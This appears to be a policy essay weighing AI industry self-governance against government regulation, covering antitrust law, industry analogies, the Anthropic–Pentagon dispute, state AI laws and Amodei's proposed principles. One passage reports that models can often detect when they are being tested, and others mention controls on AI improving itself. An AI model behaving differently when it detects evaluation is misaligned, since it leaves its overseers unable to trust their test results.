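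AI companies already face this risk. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers then quoted both men in a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of agreeing to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

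AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head offered to meet with any laboratory that has a specific concern.

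Evan Miller, a lawyer, also thinks the companies have more room to coordinate under antitrust law than the debate suggests, and describes several existing ways to do so in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. These replies are convincing for joint tests and shared warnings, but less so for an agreement to delay. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that existing legal protections are only partial, and official guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

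Antitrust law also affects penalties. King and Lenox cited it as one reason the chemical association could do so little to members that ignored its codes, since a group of competitors that punishes one of its own can look like a cartel. FINRA faces less antitrust risk because the SEC supervises it, and courts have protected some supervised rules in finance from antitrust suits. A government supervisor could therefore make an AI body stricter and legally safer. The companies lost both advantages when they dropped federal oversight from the plan, or had to drop it.

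### Why AI is a harder case

The nuclear operators had advantages that AI companies lack. Most sold electricity in regions where they had no competitor, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose customers to a rival, and an engineer who shared a safety improvement gave away nothing of commercial value. A Google employee who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would learn some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets. An industry body for AI would therefore probably have to employ its own inspectors and restrict where they could work afterwards.

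Nuclear inspectors also knew roughly what a safe plant looked like. Reactors of the same design behave similarly for decades, while an AI company may replace its best model within months and discover new abilities in a model after releasing it. FINRA's examiners mostly look for familiar kinds of misconduct, such as lying to customers, and a firm can often repay what it took. A standards body for frontier AI would have to prevent unprecedented harms that fines could not undo.

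A federal law required every sizeable plant to report its toxic emissions, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, and this allowed researchers to discover that the programme was failing. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record of near misses or dangerous test results across companies. If an AI standards body attracted praise without making its members safer, outsiders might have no way to find out until something went badly wrong.

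## Whether governments would do better

The industry schemes that worked best were backed by a government agency. Defenders of the AI companies can accept this about reactors and brokerage firms and still doubt that it holds for AI. Their last premise is only that no available alternative does better, and they usually support it with their first premise, that the companies know the most and act the fastest.

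### What a regulator would not know

Regulators know less than AI companies, since they may see only the finished product, and they also have much less money. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions a figure of $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body. Anthropic is paying one outside evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or 20 times the figure for the Center.

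Governments are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The European Union has the most ambitious AI law, but Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of its 27 member states had named both national authorities the law requires. The EU has since postponed some of the law's main duties.

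But a legislature can narrow the gap by requiring companies to keep records and hand over test results, and by putting inspectors in their offices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Governments can also hire people who understand the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and, in Rost's judgment, publishes more about its work than any voluntary scheme does. Its main weakness is that it relies on companies for access and cannot block a release.

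American regulation of medical devices shows that an agency can oversee products its staff did not design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Manufacturers know more about their devices than the FDA does, but they must produce evidence before selling them, and the FDA can order a recall. The FDA has also partly solved the problem of speed by letting manufacturers describe in advance which changes they expect to make to a device and how they will test them. Once the FDA approves this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review.

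An AI law could copy this idea by letting a company update a model freely within agreed limits and requiring a review only when the model exceeds them. The limits would be harder to set than for the AI devices the FDA has authorised, most of which do one narrow job, such as reading a scan. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised none that used generative AI, the kind that powers chatbots.

Rost points out that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so even a regulator with every document might not know what a model will do after release. But this is a weak argument for leaving decisions to companies, since they rely on many of the same tests.

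A regulator can make a better decision than a company even if it knows less about the risk. In the earlier example, the company knew exactly how much a delay would reduce the risk, but still released its model on time because most of the losses would fall on other people. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would order the $20 billion delay if it thought testing would cut the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points ($20 billion / $10 trillion). The true reduction was 0.5 points, so the regulator could underestimate it by half and still make the right decision.

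The regulator's ignorance would do more harm with a safer model. If testing cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the benefit of the delay would be $10 billion. A regulator that overestimated this benefit threefold would order the delay, at a net loss of $10 billion, whereas the company would rightly release the model without it. Real officials don't count everyone's losses perfectly. They may be too cautious because the public blames them for accidents, or too lax because their superiors want growth.

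### Who has the right to decide

Even if the companies know best and would usually choose well, it doesn't follow that they have the right to decide. A surgeon knows more than a patient about an operation, but still needs the patient's consent to perform it. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A company that releases a dangerous model exposes millions of people to a risk they haven't consented to, however well it has estimated that risk.

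Amodei has conceded much of this. Fortune reported that when a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

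Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, reaches a similar conclusion from company law. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) argues that society created limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, and so may set conditions on the companies that benefit from it. He writes that the extent of their AI use "must be decided by society, not those business entities". His point is especially relevant to companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages a court might award.

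Strine would initially hold companies strictly liable for harm their AI causes, even if they did not understand how it worked. If the responsible company could not pay, the claim would pass up the chain of ownership to a company that could, and ultimately to individual investors. He also thinks good intentions need enforcement to survive competition, and compares this to football, where even the cleanest players are making bad tackles by the second half if the referee lets fouls go.

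Rost's version of the argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's life as they please, even if they never do, so even a kind king dominates his subjects. By this standard, the public had a problem even when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, because the public's safety depended on Anthropic's choice and people could not have contested a different one.

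Rost rated the companies' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six standards, including legitimacy and non-domination, and the FDA as failing on none. These are one person's ratings, offered as hypotheses, and Rost acknowledges that the commitments may score badly because they are weakly designed rather than because the models are so capable. Britain's institute scored "failing" on the power to correct or stop AI systems, one grade below the companies, which can at least correct their own systems. A public body without authority may therefore add little control.

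Carmakers, like many other companies, impose risks on strangers without asking their permission, but they work within safety rules that a legislature can change, and voters can replace the legislators. American voters elected a president who wants AI companies to police themselves, which gives self-governance some democratic backing, but Congress has never voted to give the companies this authority. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

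National regulation would solve only part of the accountability problem. A catastrophe could kill people in India or Kenya, who have no vote in the United States, so an American regulator would not be accountable to them either. The argument from legitimacy supports letting elected institutions decide, but it does not show that they would prevent more disasters, since they may decide badly or use their power for other ends.

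### When the state is the danger

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-known reason to worry about government control. Anthropic, which had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) traces the clash to Anthropic's questions about how the military was using the company's AI.

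The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the armed forces do. It said it did not want to use Claude for either purpose, and that commanders could not depend on a company's permission. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can learn from data the government may legally collect.

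Anthropic refused the demand in February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on the military. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

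When Anthropic declined to provide a service to the Pentagon, it did not expose bystanders to a new danger, as releasing a risky model does. That weakens the argument from legitimacy, which otherwise seems to favour the Pentagon because it answers to an elected president and nobody elected Amodei. The government could have accepted the refusal and bought from someone else, but it tried to punish the company for keeping a safety limit. Anyone who wants the state to restrain AI companies has to consider that it may also press them to remove restraints.

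On 10 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted officials to have the legal power to stop dangerous releases. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

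The department cited national security risks, and the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. The episode weakens the claim that governments cannot act as fast as companies. But outsiders could not tell whether the models had been too dangerous in June, or what had made them safe by July. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

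Federal testing has the same defect. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but the analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

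Officials can reasonably keep some test results secret, because describing how a model helps attackers may help them. That would not justify concealing the procedure. A regulator that works in secret fails Bovens's information condition, as does a company that discloses nothing.

These episodes are strong evidence against giving officials broad discretion over AI. They are weaker evidence against government oversight in general, because courts, published standards and a right of appeal can restrain a regulator. The judge in California showed that at least one of these restraints worked. A company operating under its own rules faces no comparable check before it releases a dangerous model.

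### Rules that companies write and governments enforce

A government can take a middle course between trusting companies and writing every rule itself. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed one in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades and advises. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally the loss of its licence. If the company starts to cooperate again, the regulator treats it more gently.

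Persuasion at the bottom of the pyramid works because of the severe penalties at the top. A company that knows the regulator could close it down has good reason to listen to advice, so the regulator seldom has to use that power. Without the lower levels, officials must choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic, so their threats are either hard to believe or destructive.

Ayres and Braithwaite also describe "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes rules to suit its own business, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is an offence. American coal mines already have a similar system, in which each operator writes a plan for supporting the mine's roof and is legally bound to follow it once federal officials approve it. This uses the company's knowledge but leaves the final decision to the agency. To reduce the risk that regulators and companies become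 too friendly, Ayres and Braithwaite would also give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations.

California's SB 53 has only part of this design. It makes companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue follow their own safety frameworks, which must cover topics such as thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. But no official has to approve the framework, and the company decides where to set its thresholds and whether a model is safe enough. It can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break a commitment secretly, but does little to stop it from withdrawing the commitment openly.

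A company can also promise less in the document that the law enforces than it does elsewhere. Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as one submission for the law and another "for real". The separation has an innocent explanation, since a company may set itself more ambitious goals if it cannot be fined for missing them. But it also means the public cannot assume that the state will enforce the company's best-known promises.

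New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. It does add a state office that can write further rules. Illinois goes further than either state. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can catch a company that does not follow its own framework, but it does less about a framework that demands too little, unless the auditor may also judge whether the company's rules are adequate.

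The European Union comes closest to the full pyramid. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet that duty. Signatories write a safety framework, decide which risks are acceptable, and send the framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They must normally also let independent evaluators test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

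The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or recall it. These powers matter more than the code's wording, because companies no longer have the final say on whether a risk is acceptable.

The maximum fines differ enormously. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes of revenue, New York's $3 million for a repeat violation equals about half an hour, and Europe's 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, equals 11 days. The European fine is still only a tenth of the $15 billion that the company in the earlier example gained by releasing its model early, so the power to order a recall is probably the stronger threat.

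As of early December 2026, no authority appeared to have penalised a frontier AI company under any of these four laws, two of which had not yet taken effect. California's November suit against OpenAI relies on older laws. These frameworks are enforceable in principle, but nobody yet knows how a court would treat a vague one.

A federal bill, the Frontier Act, would add a review of how good the largest companies' frameworks are. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo yearly audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would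 judge whether the framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, including risk from the company's internal use of the model.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike the export controls in June, this power would come with administrative review and some access to the courts. The main practical worry is that there would be too few verifiers, so a few slow ones could delay the whole industry. A federal watchdog would check the market for verifiers every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks private audits are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

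### What the companies ask for

Many people at frontier AI companies now say their companies need outside help to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

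Company leaders signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories did not agree on a remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

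Amodei went further in two essays. In September he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and in November he set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) summarises in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
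2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

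Amodei wants the government's decisions to follow a defined procedure, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, thinks Amodei's position is too weak and wants to ban AI that humans cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

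Amodei still sees a role for voluntary action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because people want to work for responsible companies. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those employers then almost always take more interest in the practice. But he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can endanger everyone.

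David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks the companies are seeking an advantage. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often against smaller competitors. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks also said that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

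When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to go ahead. In his reply, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field together, so they can slow it down without a new law or an antitrust exemption. He said they also have commercial reasons to do so, since they could face large liabilities if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers want predictable models.

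Sacks is right that nobody needs permission to delay a model. OpenAI has paused training twice, and Altman said in September that the companies need not wait for legislation, as The Indian Express reported in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. But Sacks assumes that the two leading companies can count on each other. A company that delays alone risks losing its lead to the other, and they risk an antitrust suit if they agree to delay together. Sacks is also confident in product liability, but as Shavell pointed out, a lawsuit can take no more than a company has.

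The charge of regulatory capture has some support. Like the planned standards body, a law could burden small companies most. The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that METR receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Accenture's $1 billion contract gives an evaluator an even more direct reason to keep Anthropic happy. A law could deal with this by having a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them from an industry levy.

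Several of Amodei's requests, however, are hard to explain as capture. A company that wanted a protective law would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. But Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, says states should generally be free to go further and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from liability. The government's power to block training would apply to Anthropic too. A speed limit would bind the most advanced companies first, which could help those behind them catch up. Albergotti, who covers the industry for Semafor, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

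A call for regulation is weak evidence by itself, because a sincere company and a scheming one might both make it. President Trump pointed out how odd such a call looks, asking in a post that WLRN quotes when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The reasons given for regulation are more useful evidence. Whether one careless company can undo the caution of all the others doesn't depend on what Amodei stands to gain, and the race models support the claim that it can. The employees, who are in a position to know, also say in their statement that competition discourages caution.

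Even if the capture charge is true, it does little to support self-governance. A company that used public fear to weaken its competitors would be a poor choice to set its own safety rules. Rost adds that voluntary commitments go further than capture, because there is no outside regulator to capture. A captured regulator can still be worse than none, since it can keep out safer competitors and reassure the public without good reason. That risk is a reason to design regulation carefully, for example by exempting small companies, as the state laws and the Frontier Act partly do.

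Without a law requiring it, Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and says no incident prompted this. It also waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on future models. Amodei has suggested that legislation set this wait at 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. He may think a company acting alone can manage only the shorter wait. If so, the difference roughly measures how much competition reduces caution at one of the companies most willing to talk about it.
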